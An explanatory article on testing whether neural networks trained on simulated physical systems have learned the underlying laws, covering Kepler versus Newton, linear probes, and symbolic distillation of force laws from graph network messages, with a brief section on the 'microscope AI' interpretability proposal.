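# Simulated physical systems with known laws as tests of recovering a model's physics

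## What does it mean to recover the physics a network has learned?

A neural network is a program with very many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. After training on enough records of a physical system, such as the past positions of planets, a network can often predict what the system will do next. Its weights must hold something about how the system behaves, but nobody can simply read it off. To study how to recover what a network has learned, researchers train networks on simulated worlds whose rules they wrote themselves, such as orbiting planets, interacting particles, or the street grid of a city. Because they know the rules, they can check whether a trained network contains them and whether a method for extracting them gives the right answer.

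The usual way to explain what is at stake is to contrast Johannes Kepler with Isaac Newton. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion, published in 1609 and 1619, describe the shape of a planet's orbit, the planet's changing speed along it and the time it takes. Kepler did not know about gravity, as NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* points out. Newton derived the shape of the orbit from a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a foundation model, a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks, has also made the step from Kepler to Newton if it predicts well. Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that both men had models that worked about equally well on one task, and that Newton's ideas also carried over to new ones. Newton's formulas also cover a cannonball, the tides and the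 launch of a satellite.

### The ellipse and the force

Kepler's first law is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. (An ellipse is the set of points whose distances to two fixed points, the foci, add up to the same total.) If θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach, as seen from the sun, its distance from the sun is

|r| = p / (1 + e cos θ)

where p sets the size of the orbit and e how flattened it is, with e = 0 for a circle. Someone who has fitted p, e and the orientation of the ellipse to past observations knows every point the planet will pass through. Kepler's second law, that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, adds the timing. None of this involves a cause.

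Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses M and m:

F = G M m / |r|²

Here G is a constant of nature, and the force pulls along the line between the bodies. To get from a force to a path one also needs Newton's second law of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration. Write r for the arrow from the sun to the planet and r'' for the planet's acceleration, and the two laws together give

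m r'' = −G M m r / |r|³

The cube is only bookkeeping. One factor of |r| cancels the length of the arrow r and leaves a pure direction, and the other two are the inverse square. Since m stands on both sides, it divides out:

r'' = −G M r / |r|³

This is the equation of motion. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used it to generate the training orbits in *From Kepler to Newton*. They started with a position and a velocity, computed the acceleration, moved the planet a small step, and repeated the process.

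The planet's own mass, m, cancels out of the equation. A pebble and a small planet that start from the same place with the same velocity follow the same path around the sun, so no record of the path, however long or precise, can show which of the two it was. This is accurate only for a body much lighter than the sun. A heavy planet also moves the sun noticeably, so M + m replaces M in the equation for their separation, and an orbit can give the combined mass. Planets' masses also affect one another's paths through gravity, but Vafa and colleagues left those small forces out of their simulation. The cancellation limits what a test can fairly require. An observer can work out a light planet's acceleration from its path, but the force on it is that acceleration times m, and m has to come from another source.

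One can also derive the force from Kepler's laws, given Newton's laws of motion. For a circular orbit of radius R and period T, the acceleration toward the center is 4π²R/T². Kepler's third law makes T² proportional to R³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/R². Course notes from the University of Rochester give the general version, in which equal areas imply a force directed at the sun, an ellipse with the sun at a focus implies the inverse square, and Kepler's third law together with Newton's rule of equal and opposite forces implies a force proportional to the product of the two masses. The regularities in the orbits therefore determine the force law, but only for someone who already thinks of motion in terms of forces and accelerations.

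This contrast simplifies the history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Kepler's rules were not established laws when Newton started work in 1684. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and Kepler's method could be off by as much as a quarter of the moon's width. Astronomers disagreed about which method to prefer and could not use accuracy to decide. Newton then showed that a body under an inverse-square pull moves in an ellipse, provided it is not moving too fast. Soon afterwards he saw that the same force ruled out exact ellipses for the real planets. Because every planet pulls on the sun and on every other planet, he wrote, they "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit." Accounting for those deviations finally ended opposition to the theory.

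In a simulation with one planet and a fixed sun, the orbit is an exact ellipse. A program that fits the ellipse perfectly and one that computes the force perfectly will predict the same future positions, so a prediction score on such data cannot tell them apart. Liu and colleagues call these two kinds of model Keplerian and Newtonian. A Keplerian model fits an ellipse to the whole stretch of orbit it has seen and continues the curve. A Newtonian model computes the force from the present state alone and steps the motion forward. The state is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next, which here are the planet's position and velocity, given the sun's mass.

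### Predicting, encoding, using, reading out

People who say that a network has "learned the physics" may mean that it predicts the system's behavior, that it encodes the right physical quantity internally, that it uses that quantity on new tasks, or that researchers can extract the physics from it as an equation or a map. Researchers test these four abilities with different tools, and a network can have one but lack another.

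Several of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list (in language models, mostly words and pieces of words). It is usually trained on next-token prediction, which means giving high probability to the token that actually comes next. To apply this to orbits, researchers can divide the range of possible positions into numbered bins and treat each bin as a token. A transformer can then predict extremely well using any rule that works on the orbits it sees, such as continuing an ellipse. For this reason, Liu and colleagues hold that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, an implicit account of a domain's states and how they change.

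To find out what a network encodes, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes an input. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to match a quantity the researcher already knows, such as the force on the planet at that moment. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the fit explains, with 1 for a perfect fit. A high score shows that the quantity is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Velocity, for example, is roughly the difference between two successive positions divided by the time between them. This is itself a weighted sum of the positions, so a probe would find velocity in the raw input, without any processing by a network. Vafa and colleagues point out more generally that when a probe can decode several different versions of the state from the same activations, it cannot show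 which of them the network relies on.

Changing the task can reveal whether a network uses a quantity. This is commonly done by fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on a small set of examples of something new. Suppose a network predicts orbits by computing forces. A few examples that pair orbits with forces should then be enough for it to give good forces for other orbits, because it already computes them. A network that only continues curves has much less to build on, and it may fit the examples with a rule that fails elsewhere. Fine-tuning therefore gives evidence that neither a prediction score nor a probe can give, but it tests the network and the fine-tuning procedure together, so a poor result could come from either.

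Extracting an equation requires another tool, symbolic regression, which searches formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication and division for one that is short and fits a table of data accurately. Given a table of masses, distances and forces, it should return m₁m₂/r² times a constant. Symbolic distillation applies the same search to the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one part of it. It works best when some part of the network computes something that a short formula could describe, and graph networks have such a part. For every pair of objects, a graph network computes a vector called a message. It then adds up the messages each object receives and uses the sum to update the object. Forces on an object also add up in Newton's mechanics, and researchers have extracted force laws from these messages.

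An equation obtained this way still needs checking, because the search returns its best formula whether or not the network follows any law. A network could also encode the force and use it correctly in every new task even if no one has extracted a formula from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reveal implicit knowledge but do not output Newton's equations, and that the probes work only if the researcher knows beforehand what to look for.

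### Microscope AI and the need for an answer key

That last limitation matters to one proposal in AI safety. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, had been arguing that people could train a network purely to predict, study what it had learned, and use those insights to guide their own decisions, instead of building advanced AI as agents that act in the world. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this idea, under the name microscope AI, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He reports that Olah's example was Google Translate. Instead of only translations, a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge the system must contain to produce them.

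Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and expected the research to be useful mainly in other ways. According to Hubinger's follow-up, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), training powerful predictors looked feasible, but one uncertainty was how well people could extract the predictors' knowledge, which would depend on tools that did not yet exist. In a later review in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post, the researcher Daniel Filan used the board game Go as a test. Go programs had by then changed how people play, but people had learned by studying the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. Filan knew of no Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside the programs. As far as Filan knew, nobody had established whether the programs implement the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of Go with a correct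 theory to compare against.

A method for recovering what a network has learned is most useful where nobody knows the answer, but there nobody can tell a correct reading from a plausible wrong one. It makes sense to try the method first where the answer is known, and a simulator is about the cleanest such place. Whoever writes the simulator has the exact law and the exact state at every moment, including masses and velocities that the network never receives as inputs. They can also produce cases outside the range of the training data, such as a much heavier sun, and see whether the predictions hold up. Vafa and colleagues also use a comparison model, which they call an oracle, that receives the true state directly. If the oracle passes a test and the network fails it, the fault is more likely in the network. If both fail, the test was probably too hard or badly built. MIT reports that Vafa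 hopes good results on such problems would justify more trust where the truth is unknown. That is reasonable, but success is weaker evidence than failure, because a method that fails on planets deserves little trust, while one that succeeds there may still fail on proteins.

What a simulator does not settle is which form the answer should take. Physics often has several correct formulations of the same motion. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at displacement x, Newton's version is

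m x'' = −k x

The Hamiltonian version starts from the total energy, H = p²/2m + kx²/2, where p is the momentum. Position x changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which is p/m, and p changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, which is −kx. The Lagrangian version starts from kinetic minus potential energy, L = m(x')²/2 − kx²/2, and requires that the rate of change of ∂L/∂x' equal ∂L/∂x, which again gives m x'' = −kx. All three versions produce the same oscillation, so a researcher who probes only for force could wrongly conclude that a network hasn't learned the physics when it computes the motion correctly from energy.

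Networks do spread out over such alternatives. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that learns one energy-like function for each physical system, plus a shared rule for turning that function's derivatives into accelerations, with 172 candidate terms. After training on a simulated spring, it reproduced the motion well but still gave significant weight to 42 of the terms, even though the law is just x'' = −x in suitable units. Across many training runs on textbook problems, the networks ended up close to either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian description, depending partly on the random starting point. When Fu and colleagues added less standard systems, only the Lagrangian description kept working.

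The three accounts of the spring agree wherever they all apply, and each extends to other systems once someone writes down the new force or energy. Kepler's ellipse is not another formulation in this sense, because it agrees with Newton's law only while a single light body orbits a single heavy one, and it no longer applies once a third body joins them. A fair test should therefore accept any formulation that tracks the true state and still catch a rule that works only on the training orbits. One way to do that is to ignore the form of the network's knowledge and check whether the network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and differently when they lead to different states.

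## How is a force law read out of a trained graph network?

Comparing a network's outputs on different histories can show whether it tracks the true state, but it does not produce a formula. Researchers have looked for formulas in the messages of graph networks. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trained such networks on simulated gravity and recovered the force law from the messages as an equation. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) then tried more kinds of force and several ways of training, and the method failed in some of these cases.

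### From positions to an equation

The network starts with a list of numbers for each body, giving its position, velocity, mass and charge. Write vᵢ for the list that describes body i. A message function ψ takes the lists of a receiving body i and a sending body j and returns the message from j to i:

eᵢⱼ = ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The network adds up all the messages that body i receives. A node function φ then takes the sum, together with body i's own list, and returns a predicted acceleration:

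aᵢ = φ(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Both functions are small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 300 units each in the 2020 experiments. The steps are the same as in Newtonian mechanics, where one computes the force that each other body exerts on a given body, adds these forces, and divides by the given body's mass.

The resemblance is deliberate, but the training does not require a message to be a force. It only adjusts ψ and φ together to reduce the average absolute difference between the predicted accelerations and those the simulator calculated. (In 2019 the target was the change in velocity over one time step, which is nearly equivalent.) Cranmer and colleagues also shifted all the bodies in a training example by the same random amount. This leaves every force unchanged, so it encourages the network to use the separations between bodies and not the position of the whole group.

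After training, the researchers run ψ on many pairs of bodies and record its inputs and outputs. If the message has many components, they take the one that varies most, assuming the network uses it most. They convert the raw coordinates into the separations Δx and Δy and the distance r. Then they give a symbolic regression program 5,000 rows of masses, charges, separations and message values. The program has a much smaller search to do because the network has already reduced the many-body problem to a function of one pair.

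The 2020 experiments used two such programs, eureqa and PySR. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how PySR searches for formulas by a kind of artificial evolution. The program keeps several separate populations of formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, compares them on accuracy and brevity, and copies a winner with a change, such as a new operation or a piece of another formula. From time to time it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations. It outputs the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity. The 2020 experiments measured complexity by counting the operators, constants and variables in a formula, with exponentials, logarithms and if-then conditions counting triple.

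The last step is to replace ψ and φ in the network with their formulas, then tune the constants again on the original data so that the small errors of the two fits do not accumulate. The result is a single equation that can be used in place of the network. Cranmer and colleagues did this for a problem about dark matter. For the systems of interacting bodies, they report the formulas for the messages but no prediction error for a network that uses them. The evidence on those systems is therefore that the formula matches the simulator's law, which can be checked only in a simulator.

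### Why a message should match a force

There is an argument that the messages have to be forces in disguise if they have as many components as the force has, which means two in a flat world and three in space. Take one receiving body with list v. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the forces on it from the other bodies, and e₁, e₂ and so on the corresponding messages. Ignore the body's mass for now, so that force and acceleration are the same. If the network predicts perfectly, then

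φ(v, e₁ + e₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + …

Suppose that this holds for any number of bodies. Then it also holds when there is only one other body, which gives φ(v, e₁) = f₁, φ(v, e₂) = f₂, and so on. Substituting these on the right-hand side gives

φ(v, e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(v, e₁) + φ(v, e₂) + …

Applying φ to a sum of messages therefore gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding up afterwards. A continuous function with this property is linear. It can rotate, stretch and mix the components of a message, but it can't square them or multiply them together. In matrix form, f = A e for every pair of bodies. If A has an inverse, then

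e = A⁻¹ f

and each component of the message is a weighted sum of the components of the true force. Matching the dimensions is what makes the inverse available. The forces in the data point in all directions, so A must be able to produce all of them, and a square matrix that can do that always has an inverse.

A formula from the 2020 experiments shows what such a weighted sum looks like. For bodies joined by springs of natural length 1, in two dimensions, the search returned this expression for one message component:

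1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Collecting the terms gives, very nearly, (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The force of such a spring is proportional to r − 1 and acts along the line between the bodies, whose direction is (Δx/r, Δy/r). Its components are therefore Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), up to a constant. The message component is 0.60 times the first plus 1.36 times the second. The numerator of 1/r is the spring's natural length, a property that nobody had built into the network.

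Cranmer and colleagues called the argument non-rigorous when they first gave it, and both of its assumptions are strong. No trained network predicts perfectly, and the argument doesn't bound how far the messages can differ from the forces when the predictions are slightly wrong. The networks were also trained on a fixed number of bodies, so training never required them to predict correctly for a single pair. For example, a network trained only on four-body systems, where each body receives three messages, could add a constant c to every message and have φ subtract 3c from the sum. Its predictions for four bodies would be as good as before, but its predictions for five would be wrong by c. The extracted formulas do tend to contain a small extra constant, like the −0.0025 above, and the form Cranmer and colleagues expected allows for one.

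The matrix A can also differ between receiving bodies, since φ has access to v. Under gravity, the force on body 1 is proportional to m₁m₂, but its acceleration is proportional to m₂ alone. The network can therefore leave m₁ out of its messages, and it seems to do so. The formulas recovered from gravity networks contain only m₂, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these messages amount to accelerations. To get Newton's full product m₁m₂, someone has to multiply by m₁ afterwards or add the rule that the two bodies pull on each other equally. With springs, the force does not depend on the masses, so the simplest message is the force itself, and φ has to divide by m₁.

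If the message has more components than the force, A no longer has an inverse, and many different messages lead to the same prediction. With 100 components and a two-dimensional force, a message can vary in 98 independent ways without changing the predicted acceleration. The 2019 paper describes how a network could use the extra components. The message could carry the sender's properties, and φ could work out the forces from them and add them up. Such a network might predict well for the number of bodies it trained on, but no part of it would compute the force between one pair.

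### Four ways of training the same network

To test how much message size matters, Cranmer and colleagues simulated systems of four and eight bodies in two and three dimensions, with random masses, positions and velocities. The six interactions were: attractions that fall off as 1/r and as 1/r², an electric force between charges of +1 and −1, springs, damped springs, and a force that is zero below a distance of 2 and nonzero beyond it. The dataset held 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps each.

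They then trained the network in four ways. The standard network's messages have 100 components and no restrictions. The bottleneck network's messages have two or three components, the same number as the force. The L1 network's messages have 100 components, but the quantity that training minimizes includes their average absolute size, multiplied by 0.01, so training drives components that do not help prediction toward zero. The KL network gives a mean and a variance for each of its 100 components and draws the message at random from that distribution. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls each component toward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A component that stays at those values adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information, because it is pure noise.

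To test whether the messages matched the forces, the researchers took the two or three message components that varied most (or, in the KL network, had the largest divergence) and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives the R² of these fits for four of the interactions. A tick means symbolic regression on the messages also recovered the right law.

| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
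| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
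| Springs, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The law was recovered from the bottleneck network in all eight cases and from the standard network in none, yet the two predicted about equally well. On new simulations of 2D springs, the average error was 0.047 for the standard network, 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1. For the inverse-square force in 3D, the errors were 4.0, 3.6 and 3.4. Nobody could tell from these errors alone that the force was easy to find in the bottleneck and L1 networks but not in the standard one. The KL network's error on 2D springs was 1.7, almost 40 times that of the others, probably because of the noise in its messages, but those messages still followed the force fairly closely, with an R² of 0.883.

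The standard network's low scores show only that the force was not in the individual message components the researchers examined, and that symbolic regression could not find it there. Each fit tested whether a single component was a weighted sum of forces. A linear probe would test whether some weighted sum of all 100 components gives the force. Suppose one component is fₓ + s and another is s, where fₓ is the force in the x direction and s is an unrelated quantity that varies a lot. Neither component looks much like a force, but the difference between them is exactly fₓ. If the standard network came close to the assumptions of the argument above, φ would be nearly linear, and a probe on the whole message might do well.

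Some of the failed formulas are partly right. For the 1/r force in 3D, a component of the standard network's message gave

(0.041 + m₂ · IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r

which has the sender's mass and a division by r, but in place of a direction it has only a switch that depends on whether the other body is above or below. For 3D springs, a KL network gave 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. This would describe a spring with no natural length, whose pull grows in proportion to r from zero. The table marks that same combination, 3D springs with KL, as a success. The formulas in the paper came from eureqa and the ticks from PySR, so whether a law counts as recovered can depend on which search one runs, at least for networks whose messages match the force poorly.

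Only the bottleneck worked on charges. The L1 network's failure is puzzling because in 3D it had the lowest error of the four, 0.94 against 0.99 for the bottleneck, yet its messages had an R² of 0.002. Cranmer and colleagues do not explain this and say they make no general claims about when recovery will succeed. Because A can depend on the receiving body, the message could contain only the sender's charge q₂, with φ reversing the direction when the receiver's charge is negative. The true force contains the product q₁q₂, so half of the messages would then point along the force and half against it, and a single fit to all of them would have an R² near zero. But a formula with q₂ alone is short and the search should have found it, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fitting the messages separately for positive and negative receivers would show whether they have this form.

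The forces outside the table gave at least one striking result. For the force that switches on at a distance of 2, the L1 network's messages yielded

IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

with the switch in the right place. The method is not confined to forces, either. In a version of the network that adds up energies, the same search recovered the potential energy of two charges.

### Picking one formula from the list

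Symbolic regression returns a list of formulas, from very short and inaccurate to long and accurate, and somebody has to choose. Always taking the most accurate would mean taking the longest, including whatever terms it has picked up by fitting the network's small errors. Cranmer and colleagues chose by a score. For each formula on the list, compare its mean absolute error with that of the next simpler formula on the list, and divide the drop in the logarithm of the error by the increase in complexity:

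score = [log(previous error) − log(error)] / (complexity − previous complexity)

The method selects the formula with the highest score. Because the score uses the logarithm of the error, halving a small error raises the score as much as halving a large one. In 2019 the group used the same score with the mean squared error instead of the absolute error.

For the 2D inverse-square force, the 2020 paper lists the candidate formulas for one message component of the bottleneck network. A correct formula should be a weighted sum of m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³, possibly plus a constant. The r³ again comes from multiplying the inverse square, 1/r², by a direction component, Δx/r or Δy/r. The scores in the last column follow from the printed errors, using natural logarithms. Three even simpler candidates have errors of about 1,550 or more and score close to zero.

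| Complexity | Candidate | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | −7.32Δy/r | 1,520.9 | 0.020 |
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

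Going from complexity 8 to 12 adds the mass and the correct power of r, and it divides the error by 5.7. The logarithm of 5.7 is 1.74, or 0.435 per unit of added complexity. Going from 18 to 20 attaches the mass to the Δx term as well and divides the error by 2.3. The logarithm of 2.3 is 0.833, or 0.416 per unit. The shorter formula therefore ranks higher, but by a small margin. The longer one would have ranked higher if its error had been 17.7 instead of 18.4.

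Either formula is enough to learn the force law, since both have the right dependence on mass and distance. But the winning formula describes what the network computes less accurately. It omits Δx, although the longer formula shows that the component depends on it, with about an eighth of the weight of Δy. As a result, the winning formula's error is almost nine times that of the longer one. The longer formula, at complexity 20, is clearly the better choice for putting back into the network, even though it includes a 6.07 that isn't part of any force law. No formula in the list has both directions without extra terms.

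In the corresponding list for the 1/r force, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² has the highest score, 0.84. It includes both directions and has no extra constant. The second-best expression has only the Δx term and scores well below it, at 0.68.

The score also depends on what else the search found, because it compares each formula with its neighbor on the list. A new entry between complexities 8 and 12 would change the winner's score even if the winning formula stayed the same. Cranmer and colleagues justify the score empirically, reporting that it gave the best recoveries in tests on a variety of known equations. That is a sensible way to tune a method, but it means the rule was chosen partly by using known answers. Where the law is unknown, it would be safer to look at the whole list and treat a lead of 0.02 as a tie.

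### Pruning the messages instead of fixing their size

The bottleneck is limited as a tool for discovery because the researcher must know beforehand how many numbers it takes to describe the interaction. This is easy for forces in space but much harder for an unfamiliar system. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with SymTorch, a library that records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, runs PySR on them, and can swap the resulting formula into the network. They added a fifth way of training, pruning, which starts with 100 message components and removes them step by step.

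To prune the messages during training, the program runs a sample of 10,240 data points through the message function and measures how much each message component varies. It keeps the components that vary most and sets the rest to zero. A schedule determines how many components remain at each step. Pruning ends 65% of the way through training, and the network adjusts to the remaining components during the last 35%.

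A small example in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* makes the procedure easier to follow. The data come from the equation y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄, with a little noise and three further inputs that have no effect. The first part of the network has 32 outputs, and the second part forms a weighted sum of them. After 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 rounds of training, 18, 11, 6, 4 and 2 outputs remain, while the training error drifts down slightly from 0.0025 to 0.0019. PySR then fits the two surviving outputs as

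−9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin x₄

9.05x₀(x₀ + 0.026x₄) − 4.99 sin x₄

Each of these formulas mixes x₀² and sin x₄, just as a message component mixes force components, and the fits also include small terms that don't belong. The second part of the network multiplies the outputs by −0.104 and 0.178 and adds them, which gives about 2.57x₀² − 1.28 sin x₄ plus two small leftover terms. This is close to the original equation. With the formulas swapped in, the network's outputs stay near the old ones. The first three are −0.024, 0.194 and −0.494, compared with −0.029, 0.194 and −0.494 from the neural version.

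For the physics experiment, Tan and colleagues generated data with the code from the 2020 study. They used four particles in two dimensions and four forces: charges, 1/r, 1/r² and springs. They searched for a formula for each of two message components. The table shows how many of the two formulas they counted as having the correct form of the law.

| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
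| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Springs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pruning recovered all four laws, as did the bottleneck. Some of the successes are partial. One of the formulas from the pruned charge network was

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/(r²(r + 0.036)) + 0.086

which has the product of the charges and very nearly the inverse square, but no Δy. One component may legitimately depend on Δx alone, provided that the other one supplies Δy. The standard network's two spring formulas both contain only Δy, so the pair does not determine the force in the x direction, even though each counts as correct in form.

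The rest of the table does not fully agree with the 2020 results. The standard network failed in every case in 2020, but in 2026 half of its components yielded a formula of the right form. The KL network yielded the 1/r law but not the inverse-square law in 2020, and the reverse in 2026. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the later networks had an extra hidden layer and the counting rule was different. But they suggest that recovery from an unrestricted or noisy message depends partly on chance in a particular training run. The bottleneck succeeded in every case in both studies.

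Prediction error again reflected little of this. For the charges, it was 18.2 for the standard network, 19.1 for the bottleneck, 18.1 for L1 and 19.4 for pruning, all small compared with the typical spread of the accelerations, about 240. Pruning did somewhat better than the bottleneck on the inverse-square force and somewhat worse on the other three.

Pruning changes how the network arrives at its final number of message components, but the researcher still chooses that number. Tan and colleagues say the advantage of pruning is that researchers don't need to know the dimension of the system beforehand, and they describe the pruned network as discovering the best dimension automatically. In SymTorch's source code, however, the function that sets up pruning requires a target number of dimensions, and the program prunes until it reaches that number. In the example with 32 outputs, the target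 is 2. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a worked version of the physics experiment, notes that the pruned and bottleneck networks both end up with only two message elements.

One could find the number of components to keep by pruning to several targets and choosing the smallest that does not raise the prediction error. Cranmer and colleagues suggested a similar search over bottleneck widths in 2019. The L1 penalty relies less on choosing the number in advance, because training determines how many components stay active, but it was less reliable in both studies and failed on charges in the earlier one.

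Pruning also uses a component's variation to measure its importance. A component that varies little can still matter a great deal if φ multiplies it by a large number, but the program would cut it. The network can usually recover because training continues after the cut, and errors stayed low in these experiments.

The search for the formula also had help. Tan and colleagues supplied the precomputed separations and distance, along with the masses and charges, as in 2020. They also added 0.01 to the distance, because the simulator does so to keep the force from becoming infinite when two particles meet. This is reasonable for testing the software, but nobody studying an unknown system would know to do it. Even with this help, the candidates' scores could be close. In the published list for one component of the pruned inverse-square network, the best score is 0.35, for a formula with Δx + 0.59Δy,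 and the next best is 0.34, for one with equal weights on Δx and Δy. Both formulas contain m₂/r³, so the force law is the same either way.

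## Does going through a network beat fitting equations to the raw data?

Symbolic regression works on any table of numbers, so researchers could skip the network and search the simulator's records for an equation that predicts accelerations from positions and masses. Cranmer and colleagues argue that this search would be far too large to finish, and that a trained network breaks it into manageable pieces.

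### The counting argument

Their example is an invented quantity z that depends on 100 time steps, with five numbers recorded at each step, so there are 500 inputs. A function g turns the five numbers of one step into a single number. Adding these up over all the steps gives a total, and a function f turns the total into z:

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

Suppose there are a billion (10⁹) candidate formulas for each function. A direct search uses only the inputs and z, so it can't score a candidate for g without pairing it with a candidate for f. That leaves 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs to test. A trained network with the same layout provides the inputs and outputs of g and f separately, so researchers can fit a formula to each, with only 10⁹ + 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁹ candidates to test. At a million tests per second, that would take about half an hour instead of 32,000 years.

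These numbers overstate the difference somewhat. An evolutionary search like PySR's doesn't try every formula, and a correct g with a roughly correct f may score well enough for the search to keep it. The count also leaves out the compute needed to train the network, and it assumes the network has learned something close to g.

The figure of 10¹⁸ already assumes that the direct search is given the fact that z is a function of a sum of identical terms. Without it, the search would have to write out 100 terms in 500 variables instead of looking for a pair of functions. The network helps because its layout fixes the general shape of the answer, which a researcher could also specify without a network, and because its training produces a separate target for each unknown function.

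For force laws, the separate targets may not help much. Anyone who accepts Newton's second law already knows that f only has to divide the total force by the mass. The direct search then has the same 10⁹ candidates for g as the search on the messages.

Having a separate target for each function should matter more in the group's dark-matter problem, where both functions were unknown. The task was to predict how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the properties of nearby clumps. The distilled formula sums a term for each neighbor and divides the total by an expression containing the clump's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists designed by hand. Clumps had 71 neighbors on average, so a direct search would also have to evaluate each candidate for g about 71 times per clump.

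### A direct search without the structure

Cranmer and colleagues did run a control. They gave eureqa the features of every particle in a 6-body system with an inverse-square force and asked for the acceleration of particle 2 in the x direction. After the search had converged, one of its answers was

0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 288,000x₁/(2,080y₄ + 446y₄²) − 0.0000598x₆ − 109x₁

where the subscripts number the particles. The formula contains no masses. It doesn't even contain the position of particle 2, although the force on a body depends on its distance from the others. Cranmer and colleagues call all the solutions very poor fits, but give no error figure.

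The correct answer is very long in these variables. In two dimensions, each of the five other bodies contributes

mⱼ(xⱼ − x₂) / ((xⱼ − x₂)² + (yⱼ − y₂)²)^1.5

Counting each variable, constant and operator once, the sum of five such terms has about 100 symbols. A formula for one message, such as m₂Δx/r³, has fewer than ten, partly because the researchers supplied Δx and r. In the control run, they gave Eureqa neither the separations nor the distances, and they didn't specify that the acceleration was a sum over pairs. The search failed with all these disadvantages, so the run can't show how much of the failure came from the lack of a network.

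Tan and colleagues repeated the conclusion in 2026, writing that regression on the raw data fails to recover the forces and that a graph network is essential. In support, they cite the 2020 paper and give the counting argument, as N² against 2N, but they report no direct search of their own.

### Giving the direct search a template

The missing structure is easy to supply. PySR is built on a search engine called SymbolicRegression.jl, which lets the user fix the overall form of the answer and leave parts of it blank. The documentation of SymbolicRegression.jl gives this example:

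f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂) − g(x₃)

The search has to find f and g, and the same g must work in both places. A sum over pairs needs this kind of reuse because it applies one unknown function to each neighbor.

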